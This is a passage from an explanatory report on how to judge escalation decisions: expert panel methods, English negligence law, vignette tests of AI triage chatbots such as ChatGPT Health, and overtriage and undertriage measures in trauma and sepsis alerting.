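Structured adjudication adds rounds of rating. Reviewers first write down their ratings and reasons separately, and an organiser closes the cases on which they agree. The reviewers then exchange reasons on the remaining cases and rate them again, and a third person decides any that are still disputed. Lea and colleagues used a short version to decide which of their respondents counted as safety experts. Two researchers classified everyone separately, compared lists, and took the unresolved names to a third. Recording separate ratings also makes it possible to see afterwards who changed their rating and by how much.

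RAND, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method around 1950 to make forecasts. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic form. Experts anonymously answer a questionnaire and explain their answers, so the others can't tell which opinion is a professor's. The organisers then show each expert how the others answered, and the experts confirm or revise their own answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing, the group reaches consensus, or a set number of rounds is over.

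The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which dates from the 1980s, adds a meeting but drops the aim of consensus. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out these steps:

1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of specific patient scenarios.
2. Each panellist, working alone, rates every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). A 5 means that the two are about equal or that the panellist can't judge.
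3. The panel meets for a day or two under a moderator. Panellists see the spread of ratings with their own marked, discuss the disagreements, and may redefine a scenario that people have read in different ways.
4. Everyone rates the scenarios again, alone.
5. The researchers take the median. A median of 7 to 9 is "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". But if at least three members of a nine-person panel rate in the bottom range and at least three in the top, the scenario is "uncertain" whatever the median.

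An appropriate procedure is one whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", leaving cost aside. This is the decision-theory standard with a safety margin. With B and H for benefit and harm, as before, and M for the required margin, the rule becomes

p > (H + M) ÷ (H + B)

In the earlier example, where a miss is as bad as 50 needless phone calls, requiring a net gain worth two needless calls raises the threshold from about 2% to about 6%.

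Leaving cost aside works better for judging one patient's operation than for judging alerts. The patient's anxiety and lost time count as harms, but the nurse's ten minutes and the next patient's wait don't. A panel could correctly rate each of a system's escalations appropriate even if together they overwhelmed the service.

The method also has a stricter category, "necessary", for care that would be improper not to offer and has a reasonable chance of more than a small benefit. A reviewer could then call an escalation overtriage only if it was inappropriate, and call a failure to escalate undertriage only if escalation was necessary. Either choice is acceptable in the cases between these two standards, but four-level scoring against a majority vote can't record that.

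### One alert, three verdicts

Suppose nine clinicians review the alert for the woman with the reading of 172/117. They rate how appropriate it would be to contact her within the hour, and their hypothetical ratings on the nine-point scale are 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

| Procedure | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Five would contact her within the hour, four would not | Escalation justified |
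| Open discussion | The group compromises on contact within a day | Escalation partly supported |
| RAND/UCLA scoring | The median is 7, but three ratings are in the bottom range and five in the top | Uncertain |

The vote doesn't show how strongly the minority objected. The compromise may be an answer that nobody thought best at the start, and another group with a forceful member might have reached a different one. The RAND/UCLA result doesn't provide a verdict, but it describes the nine opinions most accurately.

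Now suppose the panel meets and discovers that the low raters took "emergency" to mean an ambulance, while the others were thinking of a phone call. The moderator specifies a phone call and they rate again: 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9. The median is still 7, but only one rating remains in the bottom range, so the alert is now classed as appropriate. If the low raters had already been thinking of a phone call and had kept their ratings, the alert would have stayed uncertain.

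Under one of the older definitions that Fitch and colleagues list, a panel disagrees whenever at least one panellist rates in the bottom range and at least one in the top. By that definition the second round would still end in "uncertain", so investigators should choose the definition before anyone rates.

### Whether discussion makes the verdict more accurate

Discussion reliably brings reviewers to agreement, as it did in the study of neurodegenerative disease described earlier. Their accuracy is harder to assess because there is no definitive standard for urgency to check their verdicts against.

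Agreement among reviewers can rise while their accuracy falls. For example, if three reviewers judge whether an alert was needed, and each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, they are unanimous in 52% of cases and their majority is right in 90%. If they talk first and the other two always defer to the most senior, they are unanimous in every case but right in 80%.

Experiments on questions with known answers support this. Norman Dalkey of RAND reported in 1969 that when groups of students estimated almanac facts, face-to-face discussion more often made the group's estimate worse than better, while anonymous feedback more often improved it. Discussion can also strengthen a view the group already holds. Moscovici and Zavalloni found in the same year that French students with favourable opinions of de Gaulle viewed him more favourably after talking. Two physicians who both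 lean towards upholding an AI's alerts might likewise become more inclined to uphold them, and the Sentinel pair did end with fewer findings of overtriage than either had made alone. However, an exchange of good reasons could have produced the same result.

Discussion should help most when one reviewer has noticed something the others missed, such as the sudden drop in the woman's pulse, because a vote would lose that fact. But groups are bad at using facts that only one member knows. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, students had to choose the best of several candidates, and most groups picked someone else when the facts in his favour were scattered among the members. Having every reviewer list the relevant facts before anyone states a rating would probably help.

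Dominant members are a familiar problem for people who run panels. Fitch and colleagues advise moderators to avoid eye contact with aggressive panellists, to restate other people's opinions, and never to ask an outlier directly why he disagrees with everyone. They think good leadership can largely control the bias of a face-to-face group, and Khodyakov and colleagues say that Delphi reduces dominance and groupthink. Both manuals base these claims on long experience and earlier literature, and neither reports a new test of them.

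There is mixed evidence on whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. For RAND's *Appropriateness of Care*, researchers asked experts to estimate the outcomes of carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a neck artery, for 45 kinds of patient with and without the operation. They calculated from those estimates how appropriate the surgery was and compared the results with the experts' overall ratings. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation for only two of the eight physicians. So an expert who calls something appropriate may not be weighing benefit against harm in a way that matches their own probability estimates, or may not be weighing them at all. Fitch and colleagues cite two studies in which panel ratings agreed fairly well with cost-effectiveness models, and a panel's median rating may well be more sensible than its members' individual ratings. They also report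 that three separate panels agreed with one another less about hysterectomy than about heart surgery, where the trial evidence was much stronger. Panels on home-monitoring alerts have little trial evidence to use, so their ratings are likely to be among the less reliable.

### Defensible in English law

English courts judge whether a clinical decision is defensible by the standard set in *Bolam*, a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if he followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion" (Gatehouse Chambers, *Invitation to treat?*, 2023), even if another body of opinion favoured the opposite.

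The House of Lords qualified this in 1997, in a case about a failed escalation. PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* recounts that two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with breathing trouble when a nurse saw that he was wheezing badly and had turned very white. A senior nurse contacted the doctor, but no doctor came. Patrick's breathing later failed, his heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital accepted that a doctor should have attended. The parties disputed whether a competent doctor who attended would have had to intubate him (put a tube into his windpipe).

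In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that expert support is not enough if the opinion has no logical basis. Where a decision weighs risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts considered both and reached "a defensible conclusion". He expected opinions to fail this test only rarely, and the hospital's expert passed. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* summarises that expert's view that the risk of total respiratory failure was small and did not justify so invasive a procedure. This resembles the two thresholds described earlier, a low one for going to see the patient and a higher one for intervening. The Supreme Court still applied *Bolam* as qualified by *Bolitho* in 2023, when it considered which alternative treatments a doctor must mention, as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains.

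This standard is easy to meet for a single alert. A call within the hour to the woman with the 172/117 reading would very likely pass, since two physicians supported it and could give reasons. A review within two weeks might also pass, since most of the original panel chose that. Opposite decisions can both pass because the legal test is whether a professional's conduct was acceptable.

A policy can't be judged in the same way as a single decision. Suppose a service receives 1,000 readings a month on which responsible clinicians disagree, and 5 of those patients are in danger. One system escalates all 1,000, and another escalates none. A responsible body of opinion would support each decision by either system, for coherent reasons. But the first system makes 995 needless calls, which take about 166 hours of nursing time at ten minutes each, and the second misses 5 patients. Escalating all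 of them is better only if one miss is worse than 199 false alarms, and expert support for the individual decisions can't settle whether it is. The requirement in *Bolitho* to weigh risks against benefits would do more good if courts or regulators applied it to the escalation threshold. The service would then have to show how many needless calls it had expected, how many patients it had expected to catch, and why it thought the trade-off was worthwhile.

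## Written test cases: AI triage under controlled conditions

To judge an escalation policy, researchers have to apply it to many patients whose urgency they already know. This is difficult with real patients because nobody chooses who falls ill or what they report. Researchers therefore often test triage systems on vignettes, which are short written cases about invented patients. The writer of a vignette knows every fact in it and decides how serious the case is. Researchers can give a system the same case twenty times to see whether its answer is stable, or change one detail to see whether the answer changes.

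Vignettes also have no patient outcomes, so the correct triage level is always somebody's judgement. The writer chooses how many emergencies the set contains, so the share of alerts that are correct won't match the share in a real service. The writer also does part of the triage in advance by picking out the relevant symptoms and describing them precisely. A real patient may ramble or forget the important symptom, but can also answer questions.

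### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service inside its chatbot, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and published the results in Nature Medicine in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs, blood tests and examination results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care, for a total of 960 responses.

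Three physician authors set the correct levels from published guidelines and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90). They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table covers the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
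| See a doctor within weeks | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

The system overtriaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases and undertriaged about 52% of the emergencies. Some press accounts give 35% as the error rate for non-urgent cases. One of them, epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), describes the system as most error-prone in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios, but both figures are the share of correct answers.

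The 52% comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which the chatbot undertriaged in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, which it undertriaged in 5 of 32. When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to the added scenarios. Pooling the six scenarios lowers the undertriage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the chatbot misses real emergencies.

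The same reviewer objected that 16 variants of a case are not 16 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the answer. That is right, so the asthma result is best read as one failure that recurred reliably. In the version with measurements, the patient had low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow of 320 against a personal best of 520, which together suggest that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the problem but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

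Changing one fact at a time in a test case can expose indefensible behaviour. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the service showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 runs. The banner appeared in none of the 16 runs when the same case included normal laboratory results, even though normal blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide. A reviewer who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect that the blood tests affected the banner.

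Among the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, the answer shifted in 3.3% of responses without a relative's reassurance and in 13.3% with it. The paper says most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was slim, at 21 of 40.

### What the "undertriaged" answers advised

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam. The prompt required the chatbot to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, state its confidence, and choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. The researchers gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models in four formats. They did not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

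| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text, restrictions removed | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, while undertriage of the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50%. In the free-text answers to patients' messages, every undertriaged emergency was scored as "within 24–48 hours", but the models' actual advice was more urgent. For ketoacidosis without measurements, they typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. For asthma without measurements, they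 advised being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so a scorer has to round advice to be seen within hours. The scorers were two language models instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, and they often rounded down. If they had rounded up, the same advice would have counted as correct.

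The answer format can also make a model look worse than its advice. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, yet each model recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered in its own words. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation improves triage performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn that as a general claim because free text did slightly worse on the original vignettes.

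The paper still goes too far when it claims that the clinical content of the advice stayed the same and that the changing undertriage rate was therefore due to the measurement. The model generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

Part of the original finding also holds up. The most doubtful label belongs to the asthma vignette without measurements, which the six other models mostly undertriaged in every format. A physician on the team, who audited a sample of the answers, thought a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours was appropriate and safe in that case. That vignette accounts for 15 of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies. Without it, 18 of the remaining 48 responses (38%) are still too low, including 13 of 16 for asthma with measurements. The six other models chose the emergency department every time for asthma with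 measurements under the original prompt, so the exam format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's undertriage.

### Asking before escalating

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than a vignette does. But the prompt ruled out clarifying questions, the usual remedy for an unclear description. In the reply's free-text condition, about 60% of the answers made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A single-message test has to score such answers as if the conversation ended there.

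*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reveals each patient's facts in up to three stages and scores the response at every stage. If there is too little information to choose a level of care, the correct response is to ask for more. Eleven models, instructed only to be brief, safe and action-oriented, asked in 33.5% of the cases where they should have. The most common mistake was immediately recommending a non-urgent appointment.

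This seems to conflict with the reply, in which models asked questions often. The findings probably differ because Hua and colleagues assign each response a single action, so a question at the end of a long answer may not count. In their example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy, and the chatbot gives advice about sitting down, reasons to call an ambulance and common causes before asking its questions. A dizzy user may well not read that far. The percentages are rough because a language model drafted the correct actions, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the difficult ones.

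Asking a question corresponds to the middle band in the threshold model, where the doctor tests before treating. An escalation is hard to defend if one quick question would have shown it was unnecessary, unless even a short delay was dangerous. A short instruction can also make a model escalate without asking. Telling GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented cut its missed recommendations for professional care from 23.3% to 5.5%, but raised its unnecessary ones from 43.1% to 56.9%.

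### Clear cases and divided physicians

A high kappa among three physicians applying guidelines doesn't mean that physicians generally agree on urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues took 914 cases from sources such as online forum posts and patient messages. Of these, 697 were clear and 217 were ambiguous, and emergency physicians' agreement on the ambiguous cases was barely better than chance.

The researchers scored 12 models on the 527 clear cases with a single correct level. Each model answered once by choosing a level and once in ordinary conversation, where another model judged how urgent the advice was. Four of the models show the range:

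| Model | Choosing a level: too high | Choosing a level: too low | Conversation: too high | Conversation: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate when choosing a level (79.3% and 78.0%), but they erred in opposite directions. Gemini overtriaged about 67 more cases and undertriaged about 74 fewer, which is less than one extra false alarm for each undertriaged case avoided. That is an excellent ratio by the standards of the decision-theory section, but half of the clear cases were emergencies, and the ratio would be much worse in a service where emergencies are rare. Llama undertriaged about six times as many cases as Gemini, even though it also overtriaged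 more.

In conversation, all 12 models overtriaged less and undertriaged more. In emergencies, they often opened with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and later listed the reasons to go to hospital. The undertriage may have more to do with long, hedged answers than with the absence of a multiple-choice question. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked chatbots to say in one sentence what to do next and how soon, the chatbots still recommended immediate assessment in 96.2% of psychiatric emergencies.

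Cases that divide physicians need a different scoring method. Suppose five physicians rate a case "within weeks", "within weeks", "within 24–48 hours", "emergency" and "emergency". The median is "within 24–48 hours", which only one physician chose. Scoring against the median would count "emergency" as overtriage, although twice as many physicians chose it.

Linzmayer and colleagues compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels by which the model's answers would have to move to match the physicians' ratings. A model that always answered "within 24–48 hours" in the example would have to move two fifths of its answers down one level and two fifths up one:

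distance = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

The 12 models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 on the ambiguous cases. They tended to repeat the same answer where physicians would have given several different ones.

But a triage service shouldn't aim for a distance of zero, because it would then send identical patients home or to hospital at random, in the same proportions as the physicians' ratings. The spread of ratings is a useful measure of doubt, but the service still has to choose one response by weighing the harms. The researchers also replaced one physician at a time with a model, which changed the panel's median 32% to 39% of the time. Swapping in another physician would probably also change many medians, because the physicians were so divided.

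Looking for a single right answer is not promising either. An expert who reviewed 20 of the cases on which the physicians disagreed most agreed with the panel's median in only 6, and with the choice of GPT-5.4, which had seen the physicians' ratings, in only 10.

A more sensible rule for such cases would accept any level from the lowest to the highest that at least two physicians chose, and report separately how often the system picks the top of that range. In the example, every level except "monitor at home" would pass. A system that always chose "emergency" would also pass, so evaluators would need to check its scores on clear cases, especially clearly minor ones, to tell whether it was distinguishing between patients or escalating everyone.

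### Limits set in advance

Vignettes let developers commit to acceptable error rates before a product reaches patients. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, did this for a symptom assistant made by Verily, a health technology company. The assistant could ask simulated patients questions before recommending immediate care, non-urgent follow-up or self-care. Panels of five physicians rated the same 772 cases without seeing its answers, and the most common rating became the reference standard, with ties generally going to the more urgent level.

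The authors found no agreed standard for remote advice to adults, so they pieced together their own:

- Under 5% of urgent cases undertriaged. They based this partly on guidance for trauma care, and considered zero unrealistic when nobody can examine the patient.
- Under 15% of non-urgent cases undertriaged. These errors carry less immediate risk, and published rates vary widely.
- Under 30% of the non-urgent and self-care cases overtriaged. This was in line with related benchmarks and lower than the rates of many existing services.

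To pass, the assistant needed the whole 95% confidence interval for its error rate to be below the limit, so it could miss at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases (2.7%). It missed 28 (6.9%, with an interval of 4.6% to 9.8%). It also failed the non-urgent limit, with 56 of 305 cases undertriaged (18.4%), but easily met the overtriage limit, with 40 of 364 overtriaged (11.0%).

Making the assistant more cautious is the obvious remedy, but whether it would stay within the overtriage limit depends heavily on the mix of cases. In this set, it overtriaged 11% of cases and could have overtriaged twice as many and still passed. It overtriaged 5.6% of the non-urgent cases and 39% of the self-care cases, and the set contained five times as many non-urgent cases. If four in five of these users needed only self-care, the overall rate would be about 32%, which is over the limit even without added caution.

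The 30% limit came mostly from what other services achieve. Meeting it shows that a product is no worse than its competitors in this respect, but not that the cases it catches are worth the false alarms.

### Whether caution follows uncertainty

Extra caution is easier to defend when the facts leave real doubt. Vignettes are well suited to testing this because the researcher can supply or withhold facts. The ChatGPT Health data include four scenarios about minor complaints that a patient could monitor at home, each presented with and without measurements. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the chatbot overtriaged each one.

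| Minor complaint | Overtriaged without measurements | Overtriaged with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat with mild fever | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Palpitations from harmless extra heartbeats | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Blood in the urine after exercise | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Rectal bleeding in a young adult | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

For three of the four complaints, most of the overtriage disappeared once the chatbot had the measurements, so it was responding to uncertainty. The headline figure of 65% makes its caution look more indiscriminate than it was. Recommending a check-up for palpitations or blood in the urine is reasonable when no test results are available. Overtriage of the sore throat is harder to excuse, because a sore throat with a mild fever is clearly minor even without laboratory tests.

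The rectal bleeding case shows the opposite pattern, but its reference label is debatable. One of the two guidelines that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite for this case is about suspected cancer, so the advice to see a doctor may have been sounder than the label.

Their physicians assigned the same level to both versions of a case, although one contained much less information. Heerschap and colleagues faced a similar problem in their comparison of two AI tools. A triage nurse had assigned each reference level after seeing the patient and the vital signs, information the tools lacked. If a nurse gave someone the most urgent level because of a very low oxygen reading, a tool working from the written history could reasonably choose the next level down and still be counted as wrong. Heerschap and colleagues therefore caution that disagreement with the recorded level "does not necessarily indicate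 tool error". Their data also can't show whether the tools overtriage minor complaints, because only 43 of the 10,030 visits were at the two least urgent levels.

Another way to measure doubt is to ask whether physicians agree. Verily's assistant made nearly all of its mistakes where they didn't:

| Error | All five physicians agreed | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases undertriaged | 3 of 312 (1%) | 25 of 94 (27%) |
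| Non-urgent cases undertriaged | 4 of 92 (4%) | 52 of 213 (24%) |
| Non-urgent and self-care cases overtriaged | 1 of 97 (1%) | 39 of 267 (15%) |

The assistant's extra caution looks well placed, because 39 of its 40 overtriaged cases are in the second column. The evidence would be stronger if the dissenting physicians had wanted more urgent care, since a case can also be disputed because some of them wanted less. The first column also contains very few minor complaints. Of the 97 cases in its last row, 92 were non-urgent and only 5 were self-care. The study therefore shows that the assistant rarely overtriages patients who clearly need a routine appointment, but it barely tests what the assistant does when patients clearly need no appointment.

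The psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues has many more minor cases, with a quarter of its vignettes at each level. The 15 chatbots undertriaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always to "within 24–48 hours". But they overtriaged 53.8% of the routine cases, 80.4% of those that needed an assessment within a week, and 47.6% of those that needed one within 24–48 hours. The average severity gap was +0.47, or about half a level too urgent.

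Clinicians disagreed more about the two middle levels than about the routine and emergency cases, so doubt about the right level may explain some of this, but not all of it. The chatbots still leaned towards urgency when they were scored against the clinicians' ratings and either of two levels was accepted for the disputed cases. Accuracy was still lowest at the "within a week" level among the cases on which at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed.

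The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies generally overtriaged more, but at least some of the overtriage did not improve safety. Most chatbots put the cases in roughly the right order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The study calculated a correction for each chatbot that shifted those lines, then applied it to newly written messages about the same patients. Accuracy rose, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. Escalations that can be removed without missing more emergencies fail the test of expected benefit. The correction still needs testing on new patients, because it was fitted to these 112 cases and may work less well on others.

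## Patient outcomes as the test of an alert

Panels, re-reviews and written cases all compare an alert with somebody's opinion. Following up patients lets reviewers compare the alert with what happened, such as whether the patient needed emergency surgery or developed sepsis. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count, how soon they must occur and which patients to include in the calculation. These choices can change the error rates severalfold, as trauma surgeons have found with their numerical targets.

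### The targets in trauma care

When an ambulance crew reports a badly injured patient, the hospital can call a trauma team of surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and radiology staff, who drop their other work. Researchers usually use the Injury Severity Score to judge afterwards whether the patient needed the team. Staff grade the injuries in each region of the body and add up the squares of the three worst grades. The maximum is 75, and a score above 15 counts as severe.

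The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of less than 5% undertriage. The College gives undertriage priority because delays can cause preventable deaths, whereas overtriage mostly uses extra money and staff time, except in disasters. That reasoning doesn't explain why the limit is 5% rather than 2% or 10%. The College's recommended limit for overtriage changed from 30–50% in 2006 to 25–35% in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss study. In *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision*, Dehli, Monsen and colleagues (2016) say that no scientific evidence supports the 50% figure. The College issued new standards in 2022 and 2026, but researchers writing in 2025 still used the older limits.

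Few trauma systems or triage tools meet the targets for both overtriage and undertriage. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, say that no trauma system in the world meets both. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, cite a review in which no triage tool for injured children met both.

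The targets are demanding. Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, followed 3,754 injured adults at 12 German and Swiss hospitals, of whom 261 (7%) were severely injured. To miss only 5% of the severely injured while keeping overtriage to 35%, ambulance crews would have had to call the trauma team for 248 of the 261 and for at most 133 of the other 3,493. Their roadside decisions would have needed a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%. The crews actually called the team for 221 of the severely injured and 753 of the others. If they had followed the official criteria strictly, they would have missed 60 severely injured patients instead of 40, with almost the same number of calls.

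Overall percentages are also a poor guide to which criteria to change. The Swiss study estimated the effect of two changes at one trauma centre. Requiring deeper unconsciousness before calling the team (a coma score below 9 instead of 14) would have avoided 28 unneeded calls and missed 9 additional severely injured patients. Dropping the rule that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 unneeded calls and missed 8 additional patients. The first change avoids about 3 unneeded calls for each additional missed patient, and the second avoids about 32. A hospital that considers a missed patient as bad as 10 or 20 unneeded calls should make the second change and not the first, whatever its overall rates are.

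### The Cribari matrix

Trauma centres commonly calculate their rates with the Cribari matrix, a table of team calls against injury severity:

overtriage = full team calls for patients without severe injuries ÷ all full team calls

undertriage = severely injured patients without a full team ÷ all patients without a full team

The first formula is 1 minus the positive predictive value. The second is less intuitive because most patients in its denominator have minor injuries and were never at risk of undertriage.

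Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, show how much this matters. Their study, known as TRAUMALERT, compared old and new criteria for calling the team at five Swedish hospitals. These are the results under the old criteria:

| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 43 | 107 | 150 |
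| Limited team or none | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| Total | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

Undertriage calculated with the matrix was 50 out of 1,037 patients, or 4.8%, which meets the target. But those 50 patients made up 53.8% of the 93 who were severely injured.

The new criteria almost halved limited-team calls, from 988 to 531, and nearly all the patients who no longer triggered one had no severe injury. The matrix rate rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, above the target, while the share of severely injured patients without a full team fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. Neither rate changed significantly in statistical terms. Still, the higher matrix rate made care look less safe, when the hospitals had stopped sending limited teams to patients who didn't need them.

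The matrix rate also depends on which patients the register includes. Dehli and colleagues studied a Norwegian hospital and included every patient who got a team, plus every severely injured patient who didn't. All the patients without a team in their data were therefore severely injured, so the matrix gives an undertriage rate of 100%. The table compares the two ways of counting, with some figures calculated from the published numbers.

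| | Overtriage | Undertriage by the matrix | Severely injured patients without a full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, old criteria | 71% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Sweden, new criteria | 72% | 7.1% | 49% |
| Taipei | 48% | 12% | 58% |
| Germany and Switzerland | 77% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Norway, patients brought directly | 74% | 100% | 28% |

The last column is the better measure of missed patients, and Düsing and colleagues chose it for that reason. Patwardhan and colleagues also used this measure when they borrowed the 5% limit for their symptom assistant. The matrix would be useless for a home monitoring programme in which 1% of readings need prompt contact, because a system that never raised an alert would have an undertriage rate of 1%, well below the 5% limit.

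The last column can overstate the danger, however, because it groups patients who got a limited team with those who got no team. In the standard version of the matrix that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a patient with a score of 15 to 24 who gets a limited team counts as correctly triaged. Some of the 50 Swedish patients were probably in this group.

A single rate also doesn't show who the missed patients are. In Sweden, people aged 60 or over had nearly three times the odds of undertriage. In the German and Swiss hospitals, severely injured patients without a team had a median age of 80, compared with 55 for those with one. Many of the missed patients had head injuries, which can be serious in an old person even after a simple fall and with normal blood pressure.

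### What counts as needing the team

The Injury Severity Score rates anatomical injuries, and staff usually calculate it after the patient has gone home or died. But the trauma team's main job is to restore breathing and circulation. Dehli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a different reference standard: whether the patient had an emergency procedure, such as a breathing tube, a chest drain or an operation on the skull.

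| Patients brought directly to the Norwegian hospital | Judged by injury score | Judged by emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the team | 81 | 46 |
| Undertriage | 23 of 81 (28%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |
| Overtriage | 169 of 227 (74%) | 188 of 227 (83%) |

Fewer patients met the narrower definition of need, so there were fewer to miss and more calls that looked unnecessary. A broader definition has the opposite effect. Düsing and colleagues also used a set of appropriateness criteria. Criteria of this kind include treatments such as transfusion, ventilation and intensive care. By these criteria, 764 patients needed the team, about three times as many as the 261 with high injury scores. Although the crews' decisions and the patients were the same, undertriage rose from 15.3% to 35.9% and overtriage fell from 77% to 50%.

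*Traumateamaktivierung nach Verkehrsunfällen* (Brune, Bittner and colleagues, 2025), a German study of road accidents, uses two definitions of overtriage. In the year after a change of guideline, the Essen hospital called the trauma team for 157 patients. Overtriage was 21% when defined as patients who went home, and 72.6% when defined as patients who didn't need intensive care. The second figure appears to include seven patients who died. The paper accounts for 43 patients in intensive care, 74 on ordinary wards and 33 who went home, which leaves seven, the number of deaths that year. If those deaths were not counted as overtriage, the figure would be 68%. Deaths should not count as false alarms, but they can easily be counted that way when overtriage is defined only by where patients went next.

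Emergency procedures match the team's purpose better than the injury score does, but the team can influence which ones are done. A patient met by an anaesthetist is more likely to get a breathing tube than one met by a junior doctor, and the tube then makes the call look necessary. The injury score is crude, but it has the advantage of measuring injuries that were present before the call.

Deaths are no easier to interpret. In the German and Swiss hospitals, 5% of the severely injured patients without a team died within 48 hours, compared with 10% of those with one. But the patients without a team had milder injuries (a median score of 17, against 22), so the comparison can't show that a team would have made no difference to them. AAST, an American association of trauma surgeons, describes one centre where only 14% of undertriaged patients died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to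 block a bleeding vessel. A high undertriage rate may therefore overstate how many people a late or missing team could have harmed.

### Sepsis alerts and their false positives

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records and warns staff. Researchers usually check these warnings against the Sepsis-3 criteria. A patient counts as septic if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and a score for organ failure rose by at least two points around the same time.

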